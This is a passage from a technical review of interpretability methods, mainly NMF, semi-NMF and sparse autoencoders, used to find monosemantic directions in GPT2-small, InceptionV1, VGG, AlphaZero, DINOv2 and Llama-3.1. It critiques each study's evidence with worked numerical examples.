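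Black and colleagues judged most of the clusters to be monosemantic in both kinds of network. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular types of animal. GPT2-small had clusters for dates, forward slashes in file paths, decimal points and spans of time, and its later layers had clusters for DNA strings and specific emotional states. Clustering the spline codes gave similar groups. One group in the early layers contained "http" and "https", and one in the later layers contained different words for the patients in a medical trial.

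### The experiment on GPT2-small

The next step was to see whether directions from a method such as PCA or NMF would be equally consistent. Black and colleagues expected these to be among the most monosemantic directions, because in theory they account for the largest share of the variation in the activations. But a direction can account for a large share of the variation without being monosemantic. In the three-neuron layer, the first PCA direction is a mixture, even though it accounts for 71% of the sum of squares of A, more than any other single direction could.

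They took activations from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 4 of GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model. The MLP contains the layer's 3,072 neurons. The input text was the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of writing from many sources. They turned the activations into spline codes, clustered the codes using HDBSCAN with the same settings as before, and labelled the clusters by reading the inputs. Separately, they ran NMF with k = 64 on the raw activations, without using the cluster labels.

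They next computed the cosine between each NMF direction and each clustered sample, and plotted the values as histograms. A sample's horizontal position shows its cosine with the direction, and its colour shows the label of its cluster. The histogram for direction 49 includes only the samples with the highest cosines and omits the smallest clusters. If a direction is monosemantic, the right-hand end of its histogram has one colour, or several colours with closely related labels. Two unrelated labels there would indicate a polysemantic direction.

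Black and colleagues concluded that the NMF directions "appear to be largely monosemantic", while the neuron axes appeared highly polysemantic. They report that the same procedure also finds monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. From this they inferred that both networks use features associated with directions, at least to some extent.

### A result that goes against the paper's main argument

Black and colleagues write in the abstract of the same paper that directions are "not in general monosemantic". The two statements are compatible if most directions mix meanings and NMF finds some of the exceptions. This is close to their own explanation of the result.

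Black and colleagues distinguish a strong version of their theory from a weaker one. In the strong version, even the best directions cross many polytope boundaries as they extend from the origin, so their meaning may change with length. In the weaker version, some features can keep one direction throughout because all or most of the paths through the network share them. They take the NMF result as a sign that such features exist, and conclude that the transformations in a layer's different polytopes must, to some extent, be similar enough for a direction to keep its meaning across all of them.

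The histograms provide some evidence about the strong version, even though cosine similarity ignores length. Samples along the same direction have high cosines whether they are long or short. If the short ones had a different meaning from the long ones, the two groups would probably fall into different clusters, and the right-hand end of the histogram would show both colours. A single colour there is evidence that the meaning doesn't change with length, but only over the range of lengths that ordinary text produces.

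The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about transformations, because the cosine test does not measure what later layers do with the samples. Black and colleagues mention comparing two polytopes directly by subtracting one transformation's matrix from the other's and measuring the size of the difference, but they do not report this comparison for the polytopes along an NMF direction.

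### What the histograms leave out

Black and colleagues do not say how many of the 64 directions passed, or give a rule for passing. "Largely monosemantic" could mean that most directions had one meaning, or that each direction had mostly one meaning. Without a count, readers cannot compare NMF with another method, or k = 64 with another k. With only 64 directions for a layer of 3,072 neurons, and a squared error that gives large activations the most influence, the factorisation probably picked up common and strong patterns, which may be easier to label than the rest.

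The range of the horizontal axis can also hide a second meaning. Black and colleagues set it by hand for each plot, explaining that many clusters had extremely small cosines that did not interest them. This is a sensible way to keep a histogram readable, since thousands of samples near zero would dwarf the few with high cosines. But a second meaning often produces moderate cosines, which a cut-off chosen by eye can exclude. In the three-neuron layer, a plot of the first PCA direction that began at 0.94 would show only pure q. Starting it at 0.9 would add the mixture, and pure p would not appear until the axis extended down to 0.49.

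Omitting the smallest clusters carries a similar risk, because a rare second meaning would form a small cluster. A sample that combines two meanings tends to lie between their clusters, where samples are sparse, so HDBSCAN is likely to leave it unassigned. If the histograms contain only samples with a cluster label, they may lack many of the samples that would reveal a mixture.

### Labels that come from the same activations

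The test can be no better than the labels, some of which are uncertain. Black and colleagues print example passages for several GPT2-small clusters. They describe one cluster as words followed by commas, and tentatively suggest that it may be conjunctive pronouns. Most of the passages for the layer-4 cluster labelled as dates come from bibliographies or endnotes, so "entries in a list of publications" would fit nearly as well. Two of the passages for forward slashes in file paths are almost identical pieces of web code. Such repetition makes a cluster look more consistent than it is, because the examples are not independent.

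A deeper problem is that the clusters and the cosines both come from the activations of layer 4. If two samples each have a cosine of at least c with the same direction (and c is positive), their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.95, this minimum is about 0.8. Two such samples must be very similar, so they tend to have similar spline codes and land in the same cluster. Black and colleagues note that samples in nearby polytopes usually have high cosine similarity. The samples with high cosines to any given direction are therefore likely to share a single colour, however that direction was found.

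The agreement is more informative at lower cosines. For c = 0.5 the minimum is −0.5, which doesn't constrain non-negative samples, so it would be a real finding if they all shared one colour. Interpreting each histogram therefore depends on how high the top cosines are, as well as on the colours.

The result is still informative despite this shared origin, because a person read the inputs and found that they had something in common, which geometry does not guarantee. But that finding is about the clusters. The histograms also show that an NMF direction points towards one cluster. A randomly chosen recorded sample, used as a direction, might do the same, because its nearest neighbours would mostly come from its own cluster, if it had one.

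Suppose a data set contains many slight variations of the mixture p + q. HDBSCAN would group them, someone would give the group a name such as "dog beside a pole", and the direction (1, 1, 1) would pass the test, with cosines near 1 for the group and 0.77 for the pure samples. The test therefore cannot distinguish a feature from a frequent combination of features. Black and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation, which is that clustering describes each sample by a single cluster even when several features are present.

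### Baselines and negative values

When there are many neurons, two unrelated vectors with entries of both signs have a cosine close to zero, typically within about 0.02 of zero for 3,072 neurons with random values. The cosine of non-negative vectors can be much higher because the products of their entries are never negative and so can't cancel. If every entry is a random number between 0 and 1, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. If each vector has equal values at a random 5% of the neurons and zeros elsewhere, the cosine is only about 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 could therefore be unusually high in one layer and below average in another.

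The baseline was probably low in GPT2-small, since Black and colleagues saw extremely small cosines for many clusters, so a raised baseline is unlikely to explain the samples at the top of the histograms. A raised baseline would matter more in a layer where most neurons are active most of the time, or if someone compared cosine values across layers.

Black and colleagues also do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, how they handled negative values in the GPT2-small samples. They write that they factorised the raw activations, but GELU can output negative values, which ordinary NMF cannot take. The appendix on smooth activation functions covers only spline codes. For some of their other GPT2-small clusters, they used pre-activations, the values before GELU, which can be far below zero.

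The method used to remove negative activations could change the cosines considerably. Replacing negative values with zero, as Ecco's code does, keeps most small cosines small. Adding a constant to every neuron, large enough to leave no negative values, would make all the samples more alike. In the three-neuron layer, adding 1 to each neuron turns p and q into (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) and raises their cosine from 0.2 to 0.71. In GPT2-small the constant would be only 0.17, because GELU's minimum is about -0.17, but adding it to 3,072 neurons adds the same vector of length 9.4 to every sample. InceptionV1 does not have this problem because it uses ReLU, which never outputs negative values.

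### When the top examples mislead

Even an accurate list of top samples can suggest the wrong meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, can appear to represent one simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. It found the same for linear combinations of neurons, which include NMF directions. Neurons seemed to represent concepts within each data set, but these concepts were unrelated from one data set to another, according to the summary of this result in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023).

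The middle neuron of the three-neuron layer would produce this illusion. It looks like a detector of p on a data set that contains p but not q, because all its top samples are p, and like a detector of q on a data set with only q. Each label fits its own data set, and only comparing the two data sets shows that the neuron responds to both p and q.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of possible sentences that common text collections cover. They recommend testing any interpretation on several data sets. The Pile is a broad collection, and the passages that Black and colleagues print include court opinions, medical articles, film subtitles and arithmetic exercises. This breadth makes the illusion less likely than it would be with, for example, encyclopedia articles alone. But the Pile is still a single data set, and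 both the NMF directions and the labels for judging them came from it.

### Comparisons that would strengthen the test

Black and colleagues report cosines only for directions from NMF, so we can't tell how many arbitrary directions would also have passed. This is worth checking because Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used several methods of analysing units (neurons) and found no difference between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a contrasting finding that the directions of single units in image networks matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. The answer may depend on the method of analysis, so results from one method can't replace a control in another.

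The type of random direction also matters. One with both positive and negative weights would have a cosine near zero with almost every sample, so it would be too easy to beat. A fairer control would shuffle each NMF direction's weights among the neurons, keeping them non-negative with the same number of zeros. Randomly chosen samples used as directions would be harder to beat. If they passed as often as the NMF directions, the test would show only that neighbouring samples have similar meanings.

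A comparison with PCA would test whether the non-negative constraint makes a difference. PCA directions have weights of both signs, so their cosine similarity to a sample can be negative, and the lowest-scoring samples need labels as well as the highest. In the three-neuron layer, the second PCA direction scores 0.87 with pure p and −0.31 with pure q, so its positive and negative ends correspond to different features.

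Showing that NMF directions are more monosemantic than neuron axes requires judging both by cosine similarity. Black and colleagues instead take their examples of polysemantic neurons from the inputs with the highest activations. A neuron's cosine similarity with a sample is its activation divided by the length of the sample's whole activation vector, so an input that also activates many other neurons strongly ranks lower. This difference in method could explain some of the contrast between neurons and NMF directions.

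A number that uses the full range of cosines would help with all these comparisons. One option is the probability that a randomly chosen sample with the meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen sample without it, counting a tie as half. Direction p gets 1 as a detector of p, and the middle neuron gets 0.67. The first PCA direction also gets 1 as a detector of q, because every sample containing q ranks above every sample without it. The gap between the two groups adds some information, since it is 0.57 for the NMF direction q and 0.44 for the PCA direction. This example shows that a mixed direction can produce a perfect ranking, but it is too small to show which method would do better on a real layer.

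Clusters and cosines both come from the same layer's activations, so labels from outside the layer would give a more independent check. For text, these could be the token's identity, its part of speech or the kind of document it came from. For images, they could be outlines that people have drawn around objects and their parts. A researcher could also factorise one half of the data and test the directions on the other half, which would catch directions that depend on a few repeated passages. Shafran and colleagues go further by computing the cosines on sentences written after the factorisation to match each direction's description.

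## Results from image classifiers and a chess network

Image classifiers with ReLU layers suit NMF because their activations are never negative. Independent labels are also easier to get for images, since people have outlined objects, and often their parts, in large collections of photographs. Collins and colleagues tested NMF directions against such outlines in 2018, four years before the GPT2-small experiment.

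### Object parts in photographs

The researchers used the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and five sets of 5 to 41 photographs from iCoseg, a collection in which each set shows the same object on one occasion. They outlined the parts by hand and ran NMF on each set with k from 1 to 4. They scored each direction by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by its heat map and the outlined part, as a percentage of the area that at least one of them covers.

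With k = 4, the directions for the Taj Mahal scored 72% for the building, 43% for the dome, 16% for a tower and 8% for the background. Those for a set of elephants scored 58% for the torso, back and head together, 36% for the head, 20% for the torso and 16% for the legs. The Taj Mahal is not a class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train VGG-19, so NMF can find sensible parts even in objects that the network was not trained to recognise.

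The directions for legs and towers may have been right despite their low scores. The marked area is the strongest quarter of a direction's heat-map values, so a part that fills 5% of the pictures can't score above about 20%, even if the marked area contains all of it. The heat maps are also coarse, which is why one direction in a later test got a low IoU even though it consistently found the wheels of aeroplanes.

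The scoring is also lenient when a direction covers more than half of several parts, because Collins and colleagues then compare it with all those parts combined, as with the elephant direction for torso, back and head. A direction that responded to heads and feet for unrelated reasons could therefore score well as "head/foot". When comparing layers and values of k, they used only the best-matching single part, which is a better measure of single meaning. By this measure, the best k was between 3 and 5. Results were similar across the VGG family but distinctly worse for ResNet-101, another ReLU classifier, so non-negative activations alone do not guarantee good directions.

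They also tested NMF on larger and more varied collections. For each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2007, which have 69 to 2,008 images each, they ran NMF with k = 1 and drew a box around the strongest region. The box matched a labelled object in 43% of cases on average, compared with 42% for the best earlier method they list. The rate was 79% for cats but only 4% for chairs. On images of cows with k = 3, the directions scored 41% for heads, 59% for necks and torsos and 22% for legs, compared with 42%, 61% and 31% for a model trained on labelled parts. The gap was wider for horses' heads, at 29% against 47%.

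For pictures of motorbikes, factorising with k = 4 produced a direction for people, who appear in 60% of those pictures. So factorising images of one class can also find directions for other things that often appear in them.

### Explaining one class at a time

Later researchers used NMF to explain why a classifier assigns an image to a class. Fel and colleagues trace this work back to concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find one, a person collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and random counterexamples, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. This method requires people to choose the concepts and find the images. A method called ACE (2019) removed that requirement by cutting the images of a class into segments, running k-means on the segments'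 activations and using the centroids as directions.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposes ICE, a replacement for ACE. ICE factorises the activations at each grid position, so it doesn't need to cut up the images. "Invertible" means that the remaining layers of the network can process the rebuilt activations. Comparing the resulting output with the original output shows how much the explanation has lost. Zhang and colleagues compared several factorisation methods on this measure of fidelity and on how meaningful the directions were to people. They report that NMF did best on both, in computational tests and in experiments with human subjects.

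*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) says the human experiments showed that ICE's explanations were more interpretable and faithful than ACE's. But this preference for ICE doesn't isolate the effect of using NMF instead of k-means, because ACE also feeds the network cut-out segments, which Fel and colleagues warn could bias its explanations. People's judgements of an explanation also mainly show that its directions are easy to label, and a direction that is easy to label may still have a second meaning.

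CRAFT (2023), which averages over the grid before factorising, also included a human study. Fel and colleagues, several of whom worked on CRAFT, cite this study and the ICE study as support for the advantages of NMF.

### Testing whether a direction affects the output

ICE and CRAFT also measure how much each direction matters to the classification, which the cosine test does not. A direction for grass, for example, may be needed to rebuild the activations for photographs of St Bernards without helping the network to recognise the breed. To estimate a direction's importance, CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. It then calculates how much of the variation in the output is due to that direction, either alone or in combination with others.

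In the penultimate layer the calculation is simpler, because the score for a class is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. If w is the list of weights and b the bias, a rebuilt sample c₁D₁ + … + c_kD_k has the score

c₁(D₁ · w) + … + c_k(D_k · w) + b.

Direction j contributes c_j(D_j · w), and setting its coefficient to zero removes exactly that amount. Because the contributions add together, Fel and colleagues could prove that several standard importance measures rank the directions in the best possible order for this layer. They tested such rankings by removing directions one at a time, most important first, and recording how the output changed.

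Removing the direction is an intervention, but in the penultimate layer any direction that is not at right angles to w affects the class score, even one that mixes unrelated features. The effect is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction as a unit. The removal is also applied to the rebuilt sample, which lacks whatever the factorisation failed to capture.

### Single meaning within a class

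When researchers factorise one class at a time, they can show only that a direction has one meaning within that class. For example, neuron 233 in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. On photographs of dogs alone, its axis might well look like a clean detector of dog noses, because few of the photographs would show a metal pole. Outlining parts of those photographs or using them in a human study would not reveal the second meaning.

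Fel and colleagues factorised images of lemons and found directions for the texture of the peel, the shape of a lemon wedge, piles of round yellow objects and green objects hanging on a tree. They then examined images from outside the class that the network had wrongly classified as lemons. One was an orange, which shares the peel texture, and another was a cathedral roof with a wedge-like shape. "Lemon wedge" was therefore too narrow a label for what the network had detected. One could relabel the direction "wedge shape" and call it monosemantic, or decide that fruit and roofs are unrelated and call it polysemantic, a choice that would not have come up with images of lemons alone.

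The direction for a pile of round yellow objects was also an unreliable sign of a lemon. The network correctly classified only 40% of the images for which this direction mattered most.

A stricter test would compute the cosine similarity between each direction found in one class and samples from every other class. Pooling directions from many classes does not replace this test, because nothing in the factorisation that produced each direction prevents it from including other classes' features.

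### PCA, k-means and NMF on ten classes

Fel and colleagues also compared NMF with PCA and k-means on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each, factorised each class separately and averaged the results. These are the scores for ResNet50, one of the three classifiers.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Instability |
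|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The paper defines sparsity as the proportion of coefficients that are not zero, but its reported scores must be the proportion that are zero. K-means uses one direction per sample and PCA normally uses all of them, so under the paper's definition k-means would score near 0 and PCA would score 1. The reported k-means score is 0.95, so about one coefficient in 20 is nonzero, which implies that k was about 20. If so, NMF used about 11 of its 20 directions for a typical image. If an image had 11 equally strong features at right angles, its cosine with each would be only 0.3.

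NMF's reconstruction is close to PCA's, which is the best possible for a given k. The paper calls the error "relative ℓ2", which suggests that it is the length of what is missing divided by the length of the original. If so, squaring it gives the share of the squared length that is lost, which is 29% for PCA, 32% for NMF and 44% for k-means. The three methods rank in the same order on the other two classifiers, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, for both reconstruction and instability.

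Fel and colleagues measured instability by repeating each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the directions from different runs and computing each pair's cosine similarity. This comparison may favour NMF over PCA, because non-negative vectors tend to have higher cosines even when unrelated. PCA directions also have no fixed sign, so one run may return the reverse of another run's direction, giving a cosine of −1 unless the pairing allows for this. These two effects could account for some of the gap between 0.38 and 0.14.

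None of the three scores measures meaning, and a mixed direction can be stable. In the three-neuron example, NMF with k = 1 finds the same mixture of p and q from any positive starting point. As evidence of meaning, Fel and colleagues rely on the earlier human studies and on a figure of the image crops with the largest coefficients for the class "rabbit". They judge the NMF directions in that figure to be particularly interpretable. They also explain why PCA might miss an important part. PCA subtracts the average and then finds the directions in which the pictures vary most. If every picture of a dog shows its head, the head contributes little to that variation.

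### Directions in a chess network

The factorisations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, did not have the per-class limit. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) first tested whether they could predict known chess concepts from the network's activations. They then used NMF to look for directions without specifying concepts in advance, citing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues, 2018) as an earlier use of the method on image networks.

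The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs an 8-by-8 grid with 256 non-negative values in each cell. The grid has the same shape as a chessboard, so each cell should correspond to a square. McGrath and colleagues recorded these outputs for 10,000 randomly selected chess positions, which gave a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block. They factorised each matrix with k = 36, producing 720 directions in all. To interpret a direction, they displayed its coefficients on the boards of 50 randomly chosen positions and looked for a pattern.

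Some directions had a clear interpretation. One in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only towards the upper right and up to three squares away. Directions in later blocks covered longer moves. This fits the design of the network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a long move takes several blocks to work out. A direction in the third block appeared to count the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Its coefficient grew with that number, in line with the features-as-directions view. Another direction seemed to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

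These are selected examples, and McGrath and colleagues say that most of the directions in later layers remain unexplained. They suggest three possible reasons: k may be wrong, the grid may no longer match the board, or the direction may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers. The grid could stop matching the board because the network's design encourages each grid position to represent its own square but does not require it. A direction may also be polysemantic, which is hard to distinguish from complexity by looking at boards, since a person who sees no pattern can't tell whether the direction has one complicated meaning or several simple ones.

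McGrath and colleagues report that the successful interpretations held in most of the 50 positions, but that only a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input, could settle whether they are correct. For the counting direction, one such test would be to add an opposing piece that attacks a square and check that the coefficient there rises. The study shows that NMF can find recognisable directions in a network trained without human examples, but it gives no estimate of how many directions have a single meaning.

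### Stability and sparse autoencoders

By 2025 sparse autoencoders had become the main alternative to NMF in vision. They learn from small batches of data, so they can handle hundreds of millions of samples, which is difficult for standard NMF. Many newer image models also have negative activations, which standard NMF cannot take as input.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, therefore tested two variants that accept negative values. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions but not in the coefficients. Convex-NMF also requires each direction to be a weighted average of recorded samples. They compared both with three standard SAEs, which differ mainly in how they keep most coefficients at zero. The data came from all of ImageNet, so the per-class limit does not apply.

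To measure stability, they trained each method four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from different runs one to one to maximise the average cosine, which they used as the score. A score of 1 means every direction reappears exactly. The table gives their results for DINOv2, a large image model, with 2,000 directions and about 90% of the coefficients at zero. The last column shows the average cosine between a direction and its closest recorded sample.

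| Method | Variation reconstructed | Stability | Cosine with closest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The two NMF variants were much more stable than the standard SAEs but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Semi-NMF missed 33% of the variation, compared with 10% for the TopK SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that, to a first approximation, half of an SAE's directions reappear and the rest are new. The average alone does not establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction reappeared only roughly, with a cosine of 0.5.

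Stability can also be high because the directions resemble one another. In both NMF variants, the two most similar directions within a single run had a cosine of 0.999, so at least one pair was practically a duplicate. Semi-NMF's stable rank of 5.4 suggests that the similarity was more general. It means that a single axis accounted for about 19% (1/5.4) of the total squared length of the 2,000 directions, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. When all the directions lean towards a common axis, even poorly matched pairs from different runs can have fairly high cosines. Fel, Lubana and colleagues regard a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but it also makes the stability score of 0.93 less impressive.

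The same paper proposed the archetypal SAE, which largely removes the trade-off. Each direction must be a weighted average of real data, represented by 32,000 k-means centroids. The relaxed version in the table, which allows small departures from this rule, was as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructed almost as much as the TopK SAE. Stability is therefore no longer a strong reason to choose NMF over every kind of SAE, at least for image models.

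The last column of the table uses the same cosine comparison as the GPT2-small test, but without labels. A high value means only that the directions lie close to real samples, which may be mixtures of features.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested the methods on images whose contents they knew. They built twelve sets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and set k to the number of objects on the list. For each object, they found the direction and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. Across four image models, predictions from semi-NMF were correct 83% to 84% of the time, compared with 81% to 83% for the TopK SAE and 95% to 96% for the archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would be correct 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the list, so semi-NMF's directions separated the objects only partly. Convex-NMF, which was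 narrowly the most stable method in the DINOv2 comparison, scored 76%, slightly below k-means.

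## Semi-NMF in language models

Plain NMF is poorly suited to most language models because many of their activations are negative. In GPT-2 the negative values are small, but newer models such as Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 use gating, which multiplies the activation function's output by a second number that can be positive or negative, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

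To use plain NMF, a researcher has to remove negative values from the activations, and the usual ways of doing so change the angles between samples. In a layer of two neurons, for example, setting negative values to zero reduces the angle between the samples (1, −2) and (1, 2) from about 127° to 63°.

| Treatment | First sample | Second sample | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | (1, 2) | −0.6 |
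| Replace negative values with zero | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |
| Add 2 to every neuron | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 0.6 |
| Give each neuron two columns, one for its positive and one for its negative values | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0.2 |

The original samples point in mostly opposite directions, but they look related after any of these treatments. Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space, and say that most work of this kind on network activations has therefore used semi-NMF.

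### Directions with negative entries

Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan described in 2010, keeps the objective of NMF and drops half of its constraint:

minimise ‖A − CD‖², with every entry of C zero or positive.

The entries of D can have any sign, so a direction can combine high values on some neurons with negative values on others. A sample still cannot contain a negative amount of a direction.

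Dropping the non-negativity constraint on D weakens the argument that the directions should be parts. In the three-neuron example, NMF with k = 2 could only return p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2). Semi-NMF can also return (5, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 5), which rebuild all five samples exactly. The sample p is 5/12 of the first direction plus 1/12 of the second, and their contributions to neuron 3 cancel. The cosine test would not reveal the substitution, because (5, 2, −1) scores 0.98 with pure p, 0.63 with the mixture and 0 with pure q, a cleaner separation than p itself gives.

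Researchers therefore usually also require sparsity. Some penalise large coefficients, so that each sample uses few directions. Shafran and colleagues instead limit how many neurons each direction may use.

### The two updates

The program fills C with random numbers between 0 and 1 and then alternates two updates. In the notation used here, they are

D ← (CᵀC + λI)⁻¹ CᵀA

C ← C ⊙ √( ([ADᵀ]₊ + C[DDᵀ]₋) / ([ADᵀ]₋ + C[DDᵀ]₊) )

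where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and replaces the others with zero. [X]₋ keeps the negative entries, without their minus signs, and replaces the others with zero. The square root and the division work entry by entry.

The first update is ordinary least squares. With C fixed and no constraint on D, the best D has an exact formula, so the program can compute it in one step. The constant λ only keeps the calculation stable when CᵀC is nearly singular.

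The second update is similar to Lee and Seung's rule. If A and D contain no negative numbers, both [ ]₋ terms are zero and the ratio under the square root is the same as theirs. If they do contain negative numbers, terms that raise a coefficient go in the numerator and terms that lower it go in the denominator. The numerator and denominator are both non-negative, so the coefficients stay non-negative.

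With the directions (5, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 5) and both coefficients at 1, the reconstruction of sample p is (4, 4, 4), with a squared error of 29. The sample's dot products with the directions are 12 and 0. Each direction has a dot product of 30 with itself and −6 with the other. The ratios are (12 + 6)/30 and (0 + 6)/30, so the coefficients become √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The error falls to about 6.3, and both coefficients move towards their exact values of 5/12 and 1/12.

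At each step, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the 1% of entries in each direction with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each direction keeps about 143 of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, they keep 5%, or about 154. They then rescale each column of C to length 1 and adjust the matching row of D so that the product CD stays the same.

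This step usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the least-squares update had already found the best D for the current C. In return, each direction uses only a few neurons. In the three-neuron example, a limit of two neurons per direction would rule out (5, 2, −1). It would still allow the pair p and q, the pair q and (1, 0, −1), and the pair p and (−1, 0, 1). The second pair works because p = q + 2(1, 0, −1), and the third because q = p + 2(−1, 0, 1). So sparsity reduces the number of exact answers here but does not leave only one.

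### An earlier use on a captioning model

According to Barez and colleagues, Yun and colleagues used a method similar to semi-NMF on BERT in 2021. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024), Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues applied semi-NMF to DePALM, which captions photographs by passing the output of an image network to a language model, OPT-6.7B.

They studied one word at a time. For "dog", they took 3,693 photographs that both the model and a human had captioned using the word, and recorded the residual stream in a late layer just before the model wrote it. They factorised the matrix of these recordings with k = 20 and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. To interpret a direction, they looked at the five photographs with the largest coefficients and at the words the direction made most likely when passed through the model's output layer.

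Semi-NMF was only partly better than the other factorisations. One score measured how well a test photograph matched the words of its strongest direction. Across 30 further nouns, this score averaged 0.631 for semi-NMF, 0.637 for k-means and 0.547 for PCA, compared with 0.516 for random words and 0.763 for human captions. Semi-NMF's directions were more distinct than those from k-means. On average, two directions for the same noun shared 16% of their words with semi-NMF, 45% with k-means and 5% with PCA.

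Parekh and colleagues also ran a small, direct test of whether each direction had a single meaning. They hand-labelled 160 test photographs for four concepts that they knew had a direction. For each direction, they took the photographs whose coefficient was more than half the maximum and counted how many showed the concept.

| Direction | Photographs that showed the concept |
|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% |
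| Black dog | 93.3% |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The bulldog direction also responded to toy dogs, which already appeared among its top five photographs. The brown-dog direction sometimes responded to dark dogs, though nothing in its top photographs had suggested this. The researchers suspect that rarer concepts are more likely to share a direction, but the check cannot establish this because it covered only four directions from one word. It also could not detect meanings outside photographs captioned "dog". It does, however, count photographs with moderate coefficients, where a second meaning often appears.

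### Concept detection in three language models

Shafran and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. The samples are the values of the MLP neurons, as in the 2022 experiment on GPT-2 Small.

The data set is small. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE directions, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences that strongly expressed each one. Each token in these 200 sentences gives one row of the matrix, so if sentences averaged 20 tokens, it would have about 4,000 rows. They factorised this matrix with k = 100, 200, 300 and 400.

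To label a direction, they gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens with the largest coefficients and the surrounding words, and asked for the most obvious connection between the tokens. One direction in Llama-3.1-8B was labelled "the word 'resonate'" and another "historical documentation". They then generated five new sentences that expressed the label (activating sentences) and five on unrelated topics (neutral sentences).

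For each sentence they computed the cosine similarity between the direction and every token's sample, and kept the highest value. They used cosines so that the length of the samples would not affect the comparison. The concept detection score is

S = log(ā_activating / ā_neutral),

where each ā is the average of the highest cosines over five sentences. A score of 0 means that the direction matches both sets equally well, and a negative score means that it matches the neutral sentences better.

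More than 75% of the directions scored above zero across the layers and models, but a direction with an irrelevant label would still do so about half the time. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. The last column converts each average into a ratio of cosines, assuming natural logarithms.

| Layer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 20 |
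| 6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 6.6 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Scores vary widely within each layer. In layers 12 and 31 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a direction one standard deviation below average scores below zero. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer does well because its samples contain fewer entangled concepts, having passed through fewer of the attention layers that mix information between tokens.

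A direction can score high even when its cosines are low. Average cosines of 0.02 and 0.001 give a score of 3.0, the same as 0.8 and 0.04. A direction that uses only 1% of the neurons may have very small cosines with neutral sentences, and dividing by a number near zero makes the score large and unstable.

The score also measures whether a label is accurate more than whether a direction has a single meaning. If a direction responded to both dog noses and metal poles but GPT-4o-mini labelled it "dog noses", neither set of sentences would be likely to mention metal poles, so the direction would still score well. However, using new sentences removes one weakness of the GPT2-small experiment, where the labels and the directions came from the same activations.

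Raising k from 100 to 400 improved the scores in most layers. The scores got worse in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. Average scores were similar whether the search started from random values, k-means or a singular value decomposition, although the k-means start needed fewer than half as many steps as the random one (1,484 against 3,325). The three starts could have led to different directions despite these similar averages.

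### Steering as a test

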